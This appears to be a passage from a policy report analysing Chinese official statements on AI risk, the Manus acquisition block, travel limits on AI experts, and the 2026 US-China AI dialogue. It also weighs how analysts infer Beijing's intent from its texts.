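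Newtalk's suggestion that the September regulation supplied the legal basis for these wider limits is doubtful, because the people on the reported list have not broken any rule. An older power in the revised Counter-Espionage Law fits better, because it requires no offence and belongs to Chen's ministry, the MSS. It allows the ministry to keep a citizen in China for a certain period if he might endanger national security or cause serious loss to the national interest once abroad. But Bloomberg's sources did not name a law, and officials may be relying on employers and informal pressure instead.

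The case of Manus's two co-founders shows how hard it is to establish exactly what such measures involve. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred them from leaving China. The Wall Street Journal described guidance and no formal ban, though the effect on the two men may have been similar. Asked about the case on 2 April, the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the situation.

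### What protection costs

Travel limits keep people in China, but they may also deter others from coming. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* quotes Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who says China had done very well at bringing AI experts home and that their trips back "might be one way journeys" from now on. He also finds the policy unsurprising because American companies offer leading researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Bloomberg expects some ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to face travel limits. If so, China would lose them before benefiting from their best work.

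Research exchange also suffers. A scientist who cannot attend a conference learns less about what foreign laboratories are doing, the danger Xi had in mind in 2016 when he warned against research behind closed doors. Foreign partners also have reason to be careful about Chinese data when a law punishes collecting unclassified material without defining which material it covers.

The Manus order changed what a Chinese start-up is worth to investors. Venture capital firms invest in young companies hoping to sell them later, and American technology giants are among the few buyers that can pay billions. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) expected the decision to chill the AI sector. Zhou tells founders and investors to stop assuming that such a sale will be possible. The new funding for Manus suggests that money is still available, though the round's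 reported leaders, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, have deep roots in China.

The Chambers lawyer thinks the benefits outweigh this drawback. He argues that start-ups in China benefit from cheap power, inexpensive engineers and plentiful data, and that an American giant may buy one simply to remove a future competitor. This argument is weaker for Manus, whose product Meta was using, than for a company that the buyer would have closed.

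Open-weight models are the hardest case for any protection programme. None of the tools in the table expressly forbids a company to publish its model, and it is unclear whether the rules on technology exports, which were written for trade, investment and technical cooperation, cover a file that anyone can download for free. Publishing the weights gives foreigners far more than most spies could steal. If Beijing counted its best models among the weighty vessels, it would have to restrict their release or accept that it was protecting the engineers but not the models they had built. It has shown little sign of wanting to restrict releases, and according to Cowhig's summary, the "AI Plus" programme promotes open-source technology as a form of international cooperation.

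Officials answer worries about cost by saying that protection should be precise. Under classification rules from 2014, officials must keep secrets to a minimum and define them precisely (最小化、精准化). The CAC followed the same principle in 2024 when it decided that companies no longer had to guess which of their data were important. After questions about Manus, a commerce ministry spokesman said the government supports cross-border business and technical cooperation as long as companies obey Chinese law.

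That reply is persuasive where officials publish what they control, because a company can then check a catalogue entry or a data threshold and carry on with everything else. It is much less persuasive for takeovers and travel. The Manus order gave no reasons that would help another founder work out the limits. Officials are said to choose the names on the reported travel list one by one, which may make it the most precise tool, but a graduate deciding whether to join DeepSeek cannot find out whether the job will put her on the list.

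## How analysts infer intent from official Chinese texts

Beijing has neither explained the Manus order nor confirmed the travel list, so foreign analysts have to infer its intentions. Some look at capabilities, asking what China could do with its chips, models and missiles, and assume the worst. In *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, Scobell and He (2026) object that this leaves out half of the evidence, since the Party and the state publish many speeches, plans and commentaries about what they want.

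One of Scobell and He's examples is the 125% tariff Washington imposed on Chinese goods in April 2025, believing that a country so dependent on exports would have to give in. Beijing responded with its own tariffs and restrictions on rare earths. Scobell and He attribute this response to the priority Chinese leaders give to the Party's standing at home, which a quick surrender would have damaged. The explanation is plausible, but they offer it after the event, so it does not show that a reader of official texts would have predicted the outcome.

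Official texts are also propaganda, and a government could use them to mislead foreigners. The risk is smaller with instructions to China's own officials, because false instructions would mislead them too.

### From the wording to the budget

Analysts begin with the exact Chinese words. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study of how Beijing signals that it may use force, Godwin and Miller (2013) rely on leaders' statements as published in Chinese media, including the official translations, because officials have checked both. They are more cautious about remarks reported only by foreign media. Accounts of the same conversation can differ widely. After Trump and Xi spoke by telephone in February 2026, Trump only mentioned Taiwan as one of the topics, while Chinese media reported that Xi had told him to handle arms sales to the island with "extreme caution".

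An analyst who has the Chinese text can also see how the author uses a phrase elsewhere. In the third part of his April article, which Huazhong University of Science and Technology reprinted, Chen wants researchers to track the 潜在风险 ("potential risks") in every key field of national security. The phrase is therefore part of his ministry's usual vocabulary, and his use of it for frontier technology is no sign of special alarm about AI.

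Analysts next assess the text's authority and audience. They judge its authority by its place in the political ranking of speeches, plans, laws and articles. To account for audience, Scobell and He advise comparing what Beijing tells foreigners with what it tells people at home. If the two differ, the version for Chinese officials is usually the better guide to intent, because officials have to act on it.

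Official texts show only part of the process. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, RAND's study of the Party's set formulas, or *tifa*, Wang (2025) explains that officials argue in an internal system (内部) and publish what they have agreed in an open one (公开). In the 1980s, a Party research group on political reform spent two days, according to two participants, debating which phrase should sum up its decision, but outsiders saw only the phrase it chose.

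Analysts then compare the text with earlier formulas, because a small change in wording can matter more than a long new passage. In 2013, for example, the Party changed its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive". In *Sources of instability*, von Sydow (2025) applies this method to the 2025 white paper on national security. He treats phrases such as "Cold War mentality" as mostly conventional, and separates them from the specific charges that Washington has turned trade into a weapon and is trying to break up global supply chains.

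Wang also looks at who repeats a formula. Chinese officials show loyalty by repeating a new formula word for word, a practice called 表态 (*biaotai*), so an official who stays silent or changes the wording may disagree with it. His case study is "coordinating development and security", a principle that Party leaders resisted before they endorsed it and that Chen and almost every other official now cite.

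Looking for the same phrase in higher-level documents can overturn a conclusion from the earlier steps. An analyst who compared only Chen's own articles might attribute the clause on frontier technology to his ministry and miss Xi's similar instruction from 2018. A second search finds Xi's 30 January 2026 speech to the Politburo on future industries, which Huanqiu reprints from *Qiushi*. In it, Xi wants systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that officials can prepare for new risks such as technology getting out of control (技术失控).

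Xi's words differ from Chen's, so Chen probably did not take his phrase from the speech. The speech still makes it more likely that Chen meant harm caused by the technology itself. In the speech, which covered future industries in general and not only AI, Xi raised loss of control with Party leaders six months before he raised it in front of foreign guests in Shanghai. *Qiushi* printed the speech three issues after Chen's article, so an analyst who relied on the journal in April would have missed it.

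Finally, the analyst checks whether anyone has paid for the policy, written it into law or enforced it. The Council on Geostrategy (2022), a British think tank, describes how researchers use building tenders, recruitment advertisements, local government websites and satellite photographs to learn what Chinese authorities are doing. A tender for Chen's AI supervision platform would at least name a buyer. A recruitment notice for an office that protects "weighty vessels" would show that the programme exists. But a security ministry can buy and hire in secret, so a lack of public tenders or job notices is weak evidence that nothing is happening.

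### Cheap talk and costly signals

Scholars of international relations call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Governments often have reason to exaggerate their resolve, because a rival who believes them may offer better terms. A statement or act is more believable if it would be damaging to someone who did not mean it.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two types of costly signals that leaders can use to make their intentions credible. They can sink costs by spending money in advance that they cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands so that backing down later would hurt them, usually by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking.

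In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs, because those who would not follow through avoid the cost. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that the logic against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case and leaves the reason unexplained.

By this standard, Chen's clause on frontier technology is weak evidence of intent, because he commits no money, sets no deadline and makes no promise that anyone could accuse him of breaking. The Manus order had an economic cost, because it made Chinese start-ups less attractive to foreign investors. It is therefore much better evidence that Beijing wants to keep AI companies out of American hands than articles about protecting core technology are.

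Fearon's model fits Chinese security texts imperfectly because it is about messages to other states, while Chen was writing mainly for Party officials. Inside a bureaucracy, even an article with no budget attached may lead subordinates to spend time and money on what they think the minister wants.

It is also unclear who would punish a Chinese leader for backing down, because he faces no opposition party or free press. Scobell and He answer that China's rulers fear their own people's anger most. That is convincing for Taiwan or a trade war, which the public follows closely, but less so for an AI supervision platform, which the government could quietly drop.

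### What graded warnings show

Godwin and Miller study a field where analysts can check a long record of Chinese wording against events. They sort official warnings into three parallel hierarchies. Leaders' statements range from those of provincial chiefs to those of the general secretary, diplomatic protests from a spokesman's press briefing to a statement by the whole government, and People's Daily commentary from articles under special bylines to editorials. As a dispute worsens, Beijing issues warnings at higher levels and in harsher stock phrases. It says an opponent is "playing with fire" when the warning is mild and, when it is much more severe, tells the opponent not to complain later of having had no clear warning.

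In July 1999 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, described relations across the strait as those between two states. Beijing's offices for Taiwan affairs replied within two days, and People's Daily published a commentator article on 14 July. On 10 August the newspaper published an article signed "Observer", a byline it had not used since the 1960s. It published six more commentator articles between 7 and 16 September, while generals declared that their forces were ready.

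China's warnings over Taiwan subsided after President Clinton reassured Beijing about American policy and a proposal to give Taiwan a seat at the United Nations failed. Godwin and Miller consider these warnings the clearest threats of war since the end of the Cold War, yet China did not attack. Nobody can tell from this case whether Beijing was bluffing, because it stopped once it had enough of what it wanted.

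Their main advice, to judge a warning by the authority of its source rather than by how alarming it sounds, applies to technology too. The phrases that precede a war also appear in minor newspaper columns, where they mean little. Ministers' statements rank third among the four levels of leaders' statements, so Chen's articles deserve attention but carry much less authority than a speech by Xi.

The rest of the method is harder to apply to warnings about AI. A military warning is directed at a known opponent and includes a demand the opponent can meet, and analysts can identify from decades of cases which phrases came before the use of force. Chinese warnings about AI have no comparable record, so nobody yet knows which phrases come before a ban or a new law.

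### Weighing an article and a law

The rule for weighing such evidence is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely one explanation is compared with another before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the chance if the second is true.

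Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Beijing would hold back a leading Chinese AI model that it considered dangerous, even if this helped the United States. The two possible intentions are to hold it back ("restraint") or not ("no restraint"). The numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic. The analyst starts with a 20% chance of restraint, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25).

A minister publishes an article calling for better assessment and prevention of frontier risks. If Beijing intends restraint, he is very likely to write this, say 90%. But he is likely to write it even if Beijing does not, say 75%, because he would still want to watch foreign systems and repeat Xi's instructions. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.75, or 1.2, which raises the odds of restraint from 0.25 to 0.30 and the probability from 20% to 23%.

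Next, the legislature passes a law that requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and lets a regulator stop a release. The analyst had estimated a 30% chance of such a law within two years if the state intended restraint, and a 3% chance if it did not. The ratio of these chances is 10, so the odds of restraint rise tenfold to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

| Invented evidence | Chance under restraint | Chance without restraint | Likelihood ratio | Odds of restraint | Probability of restraint |
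|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Minister's article | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Article, then a binding law | 30% | 3% | 10 | 3.00 | 75% |
| Article, then no such law in two years | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 0.22 | 18% |

Although the law was less likely than the article under both intentions, it is stronger evidence because it was ten times as likely under one intention as under the other. Costly signals matter for the same reason, since a government that did not intend restraint would seldom accept the burden of such a law. A law that provided for monitoring risks but named no agency or penalty, like the new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, would be likely under either intention, so its likelihood ratio would be much closer to the article's.

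Analysts can overestimate this probability if they count repeated phrases as independent evidence. If ten outlets print the minister's phrase and the analyst gives each appearance a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the probability rises from 20% to 61%. But official outlets have to repeat such phrases, so the tenth appearance adds almost nothing to the first.

Wang thinks Xi's tighter control of the media has made official wording a clearer signal than it was in the 1970s, when American intelligence analysts complained that the same phrase could mean different things at different times. This control makes the Party line easier to identify, but it also makes each repetition less informative.

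The conclusion also depends on the analyst's initial estimate, so two analysts who give each text the same weight can still disagree about China. Someone who began at 60% would reach 64% after the article and 95% after the law.

Nobody knows the true percentages, but the past gives some guidance. Xi's 2018 instruction has not yet led to a comprehensive AI law, so the phrase can evidently circulate for years without one. Analysts should therefore keep its likelihood ratio close to 1.

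### Where readings go wrong

*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and a short quotation may not show which is meant. In 2024 TC260 issued *anquan* requirements for generative AI that tell companies to be careful with models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, which are AI safety concerns in the Western sense. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) also quotes passages that list content inciting people to overthrow the socialist system among the main *anquan* risks. Companies must also suspend users who ask for "illegal" or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. A reader who saw only the sentence about self-copying would misjudge the purpose of most of the rules.

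Analysts also often mistake one institution's view for that of the whole state. Foreign reporters have so often presented Global Times as the voice of the government that one critic began a Twitter campaign to ignore the paper, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017). Analysts can misread a ministry just as easily. The MSS, for example, warned about foreign consultancies while the premier was courting foreign business.

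The problem is harder to notice when analysts combine several texts. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers each comment on the same four translated documents: a State Council meeting report, remarks by a vice-minister of science, a CAICT white paper, and a journal article by a journalism professor and a master's student. The fears about American hegemony and ChatGPT's influence on public opinion come mainly from the journal article, and both analysts attribute them correctly.

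Creemers puts risk management first when he sums up the four documents as China's approach. In the two analysts' own accounts, the most senior sources, the vice-minister and the State Council meeting, dealt mainly with what AI could do for the economy. Creemers may be right on other evidence, but the four documents do not show that risk management comes first.

Analysts also mistake stock phrases for new policy, as StratNews Global did with Chen's five struggles. Counting words does not prevent such misreadings, and Wang criticises analysts who draw political conclusions from how often a word appears in a single speech. Counting mentions of AI in the five-year plan would be just as misleading about security, since the part on national security never mentions it.

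Selective quotation can make China look more dangerous or more reassuring than it is. The claim that China is planning to attack Taiwan usually rests partly on senior officials' statements about the necessity of unification. An article in War on the Rocks, an American website on defence, argues that these statements do not show a decision to use force, and that the most compelling evidence would be signs that Beijing had put unification above its other goals. Brookings recommends suspicion whenever a Western scholar finds that all Chinese voices agree, and warns against drawing only on sources that share one view.

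### The 2024 comparison of Chinese and American statements

Wasil and Durgin made an early attempt to compare how experts and officials in the two countries talk about extreme risks from AI. For the Chinese side, they first searched for 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) and used the results to find further terms, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They searched for American statements in a similar way. In both countries they preferred statements by policymakers, experts at leading companies and senior academics who might advise the government.

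A comparison of Chinese and American statements found people in both countries who worried about rapid self-improvement by AI, artificial general intelligence and systems that escape human control. The Chinese statements included rules against politically forbidden content, while the American ones included plans for a national AI safety institute, which China did not yet have.

Wasil and Durgin's method limits what their results can show. They deliberately looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or safety and security threats, so they were almost certain to find concern on both sides. They did not try to establish how many people doubted these dangers. They used only public statements and describe their selection as subjective and not comprehensive.

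The study also quotes different kinds of people for each country. Of the seven Chinese examples on safety and security, four come from scientists and three from the same TC260 document. None comes from a minister or Party leader, while three of the five American examples come from members of Congress. The study is therefore good evidence that some prominent Chinese scientists and one standards body took extreme risks seriously by 2024, but weak evidence about whether the leadership did.

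The search terms would also miss much of what Chinese security officials write. Chen's April 2026 article contains none of the three.

MIRI's 2026 collection of Chinese statements is more recent and includes senior leaders, but its selection has the same weakness. A fairer test would be to choose the documents before reading them, such as everything Chen and the CAC published in a given period, and count both those that mention loss of control and those that don't. Wang's work on "coordinating development and security" is closer to this. He counts references to the formula in Chinese newspapers from 2002 to 2021, so his evidence includes the years when few papers used it.

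## Competing Western readings and the evidence for each

Western analysts have drawn four conclusions from what Chinese officials say about AI risk. Some think Beijing mainly fears for Communist Party rule, while others think it mainly wants more power over its rivals. A third, more hopeful group takes the warnings as a sign that China would cooperate. A fourth believes that Chinese officials really fear a catastrophe and intend to compete anyway. The analysts disagree partly because some work from a minister's article and others from a white paper, speeches to foreigners or a technical framework.

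### Fear for Party rule

Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard, on Chen's September article puts hostile "public-opinion wars" at the top of Beijing's concerns. It acknowledges that Chen emphasised safety, but says he sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. Only the first is about Party rule, so the report supports this view less firmly than its headline on political stability suggests. The Financial Times report from the same month is also mixed, because it describes anxiety about foreign hacking tools as well.

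Von Sydow makes a fuller case from the May 2025 white paper on national security. In his reading, the white paper places the survival of the Party and the socialist system above everything else, and treats any erosion of Party control as a danger to the nation's existence. It lists AI among the "new domains" of security, with cyber, data and biological threats. It also expresses concern about how the internet has changed people's values and behaviour, and calls for a balance between technology and employment, which von Sydow thinks probably refers to rising unemployment. Chen's six AI risks do not include job losses, so on this point the white paper supports the view better than Chen's article does. Von Sydow concludes that the leadership seems to doubt that the Party's grip is firm and is preparing for a more volatile future.

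The white paper is specific about foreign threats, with precise charges against Washington over trade, but it discusses domestic ones in what von Sydow calls "veiled, conceptual language". His conclusion about fear at home therefore rests on the vaguer part of the document. He also concedes that the emphasis on regime security is traditional, so it cannot show that AI has made officials more afraid.

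Von Sydow could answer that no government would publish a specific account of how it might lose power. The drafters also connect the two kinds of threat themselves when they accuse foreigners of trying to "westernize and divide" China. This is a fair answer, but it makes his view hard to refute, because clear and vague language would both count as evidence of fear.

Even if the view is right, it doesn't settle how Beijing would behave towards other countries. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, bases its case for talks on the Party's interest in keeping power. An AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten Party rule. The Center thinks Beijing probably worries less about Chinese laboratories, which Chinese leaders believe they control, than about an American company releasing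 a model too early under pressure from competitors and investors. Those leaders would then have a selfish reason to find out what Washington was doing about the problem. The Center quotes no Chinese official who ranks the dangers this way, so its argument rests on inferred interests, but it shows that fear for the regime and willingness to cooperate can coexist.

### Building leverage

Trivium China published a short note on Chen's April article the day it appeared. Trivium highlighted his call for "proactive shaping" and concluded that this "signals that Beijing intends to keep building out leverage". Leverage here presumably means the ability to punish another government for doing something Beijing dislikes, for example by withholding a mineral its factories need. Trivium also thought the Iran war had made Beijing more eager to diversify its energy and supply chains, rely on its own technology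 and put AI to military use.

The note states this conclusion in one sentence without arguing for it. The phrase it relies on is also weak evidence, because most of what Chen lists under "shaping" is police work and public vigilance. Only his wish for a larger role in global security governance has much to do with pressure on other states.

Trivium could have found better support elsewhere in Chen's articles. In April he also told officials to hit back in tariff, trade and technology wars. The CSIS introduction to Chen's 2024 article highlights improved "counter-sanctions mechanisms" and more assertive promotion of China's security principles abroad. These passages support the idea that he wants tools for putting pressure on rivals, but hitting back and countering sanctions are both responses to a rival's actions. A state would build the same tools to deter pressure as to apply it, and Chen's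 wording does not make clear which he intends.

China's mineral exports are the clearest example of such a tool in use. In December 2024 Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. Most observers took the ban as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology. Beijing later suspended it, and on 24 November 2026 the commerce ministry extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that this was "not an elimination of China's export-control regime". Exporters still need licences and still cannot sell to American military users.

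The suspended ban is very useful in a negotiation because Beijing can bring it back by letting the suspension expire. The example fits Trivium's conclusion well, but it is little evidence about Chen, because the commerce ministry controls the minerals and the ban is sixteen months older than his article. The suspension also ends soon after the two countries' trade truce, which runs until 10 January, so it could be ordinary bargaining over tariffs.

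### Warnings as a willingness to coordinate

MIRI published its collection of encouraging Chinese statements in two versions, in April and July 2026. Both begin with the claim that Beijing has regularly shown since at least 2017 that it is willing to discuss global AI rules. MIRI presents the statements as evidence that the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures want to coordinate on AI.

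The July version has twelve entries. Seven are official statements or agreements:

- Xi's speech in Shanghai that month;
- Ding Xuexiang's remarks at Davos in 2025;
- Xi's agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons in 2024;
- Zhang Jun's briefing to the UN Security Council in 2023;
- Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global framework on AI "as soon as possible";
- the Global AI Governance Initiative, with a follow-up from 2025;
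- the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which both China and the United States signed.

The other five cover the China AI Safety and Development Association and individual scholars. In one, Yi Zeng says on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders that there is not yet a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. In another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that the two countries should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI".

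MIRI cites no text from the Ministry of State Security, although Chen's April article had been out for three months. All seven of the official entries were addressed to foreigners or agreed jointly with them. The April version had one entry about a text for Chinese officials, which MIRI dropped in the July version. That entry quoted The Economist, which had argued in 2024 that Xi took fears of AI catastrophe seriously because a Central Committee plenum in July 2024 had listed AI risks with biohazards and natural disasters and called for monitoring AI safety. The plenum's decision was in one way better evidence than the speeches, since Party bodies have to carry it out. But The Economist assumed that "AI safety" meant protecting people from the technology, and the Chinese term, *anquan*, does not necessarily mean that.

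A government can also be willing to discuss rules without being willing to accept limits. Most of the official statements call for a broad framework, often under the United Nations, and commit China to very little. MIRI could reply that it claims only a willingness to engage, and that the agreement with Biden shows Xi accepting a specific restriction. That is enough to defend the modest claim, but not to conclude that China would slow its AI development if the United States did, because none of the twelve entries records a senior official offering to do so.

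### Real concern alongside rivalry

Sheehan and Singer draw a more mixed conclusion from version 2.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*. They think the experts behind it take loss of control and weapons of mass destruction seriously, because the drafters went into technical detail and the first version had already led to standards. But they do not treat it as an offer to other governments. The CAC's experts released it during China's own cybersecurity week in September 2025. During the UN General Assembly a week later, China instead presented a separate, vaguer initiative that urged other countries to spread AI through their economies.

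Sheehan and Singer see the Framework as a model that other countries may copy, but not as groundwork for "any specific international agreement on AI". They find that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk, in both its writing and its actions. They hope the technical detail will give substance to talk about safety that had been mostly symbolic.

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, reaches a similar view from negotiations with Beijing. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that it took more than a year to agree on a joint statement that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, though hardly anyone disputes the principle. He describes Chinese officials as inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had opposed similar language in other forums, so China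 also had to accept a visible difference with Moscow. An official meeting on AI risks in Geneva earlier in 2024 had produced no significant results.

Sullivan still thinks the statement shows that the two countries can manage risks while competing. He was responsible for that diplomacy, so he has reason to rate its main result highly. He expects further agreements to be harder than nuclear arms control was, because inspectors cannot establish what an algorithm can do as easily as they can count missiles, and the same model may serve both medical research and war.

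This view is weak because it fits almost anything Beijing might do. Its proponents can explain a decision to talk as a sign of concern and a refusal as a sign of competition. Sheehan, Singer and Sullivan partly avoid this problem by also making narrower claims, which imply that agreements will be slow and limited and that safety standards will develop faster at home than through diplomacy. Those claims would have been wrong if Beijing had refused all talks on AI or had agreed to hold back its best models.

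### Whether anyone finds a plan to act against foreign AI

None of these analysts finds an intention in the Chinese texts they discuss to act against a rival's AI projects, such as by sabotaging a data centre or disabling a laboratory's computers. Trivium comes closest in tone, but the leverage it describes is pressure on a government rather than on AI projects. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably fears American laboratories more than Chinese ones. Such fear could give a state a motive for sabotage, but the Center infers from it that Beijing should want to talk.

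Theories of AI deterrence predict that a state would threaten or attack a rival's AI projects to prevent the rival from gaining a decisive lead, on the assumption that it would find such a lead intolerable. This may prove accurate for China, but it is a prediction about any state in that position, not evidence of what Chinese officials intend.

Chen's articles support one premise of such theories, since he writes that the side with better algorithms will hold the initiative in war. He wants China to meet that danger by building better AI, protecting its technology and repairing its defences. His remark about war does not by itself show that China plans to attack foreign laboratories.

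The absence of such a plan from published texts doesn't show that none exists. No security ministry would announce one in *Qiushi*, so Chen's silence is about equally likely whether or not there is a plan.

### The AI dialogue from September to December

The AI talks that began in September 2026 are a better test of the four views because both governments had to make choices about them. Shortly before the talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, the post attacked Anthropic and set out two principles: the talks should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and Washington should show that any rules bound American companies before it asked China to restrict its own models. The Center also discusses a Chinese proposal to jointly test, and possibly regulate,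 AI capabilities that could do serious harm.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Four days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the Chinese side.

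When Xi visited Washington later that week, he and Trump agreed to set up the alert channel and continue the dialogue. The next round was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term. Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), uses the plainer name "China-US AI dialogue" and says it covers both the risks and the benefits of AI. Beijing also called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing the technology, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

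Bessent described a narrower purpose on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that a week later the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Without such details, a Chinese official who learned that a model had escaped its developer's control would not know whether it was serious enough to report or whom to tell.

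Rivalry continued in the same weeks. On 16 November Washington tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters needed licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States were exempt. The Chinese commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen. The Chinese account of their meeting did not mention chips.

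Xi did raise human control there, repeating to Trump the warning from his July speech. He said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it "under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit the same day, Trump opposed global regulation that might control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He later told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but did not specify them, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

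Bessent is the only source for the most striking result. On 20 November he told CNBC that Xi and Trump had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government put this into a written statement after the meeting. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

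This makes the military understanding weaker evidence of Chinese intentions than the nuclear statement of 2024, which both governments published. A real restriction would also slow the Chinese armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that they want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an opponent does. They would lose some of that speed if officers had to approve every important step, but very little if a commander only had to approve the whole operation. Bessent did not say which kind of approval he meant.

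In mid-November the next round of the AI dialogue was set for the 27th, again as part of the trade talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November Abiri still described it as due that month and argued that the two governments should now discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. No public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by 3 December, so it is unclear whether it took place.

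The talks also coincided with a general improvement in relations. American and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their navies' working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi were about to meet in Miami, for the fourth time that year. Beijing may therefore have agreed to discuss AI because it was agreeing to discuss many things, rather than because AI alarmed it.

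### Open models as a second test

Beijing's defence of Chinese open-weight models is harder to explain as diplomatic courtesy. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, White House officials accused Chinese developers of copying American models by "distillation", or training a new model on the answers of a better one. The Trump administration reportedly considered action against Chinese open models. It had taken none by September, after strong opposition from American technology companies, according to the Center for American Progress. Chinese officials had also warned against a ban in talks with Americans.

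If Beijing mainly feared for Party rule, we would expect it to be nervous about open models, because users can try to remove their safeguards against forbidden political content. TC260's experts warned in 2025 that criminals could misuse open models, but Sheehan and Singer point out that the experts' only proposed remedy was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others. The Party evidently considers the political risk tolerable, perhaps because it can still control the companies and online services through which most Chinese people use AI.

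Trivium's view explains this conduct more easily. Foreign companies that build their products on Chinese models give China commercial influence and a say in technical standards. A government that wanted leverage would fight to keep those customers, but so would any government with a successful export industry. Open weights are also a poor means of coercion, because China cannot take back a model that foreigners have already downloaded.

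The most awkward evidence for those who expect cooperation is that Beijing has not publicly offered to limit its open models in return for something from Washington, such as fewer chip controls. A government that put the danger of misuse first might have made that offer. According to the Center for American Progress, some experts did interpret Xi's July call for human control as a hint that he might restrict open models if security problems arose. Doing so would be a real sacrifice for the sake of safety.

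### What each view predicted

Apart from a few forecasts in Sheehan and Singer's article, the analysts did not publish any. The expectations in this table are therefore inferences from their arguments, and someone defending one of these readings could dispute some of them.

| View | What its holders should have expected | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear for Party rule | Talks about threats to order; tight limits on models the Party cannot supervise | Xi raised human control; China kept defending open models |
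| Building leverage | AI talks tied to trade; export controls held in reserve; resistance to bans on Chinese models | The talks ran under the trade mechanism; the minerals ban stayed suspended, not repealed; Chinese officials warned against a ban on open models |
| Willingness to coordinate | Quick agreement to talk; proposals from Beijing; some readiness to accept limits | China agreed to a dialogue and an alert channel; it announced no limit on its own developers |
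| Concern alongside rivalry | Narrow agreements with slow follow-up; no slowdown in development | The channel had no published procedures; chip restrictions and threats of retaliation continued |

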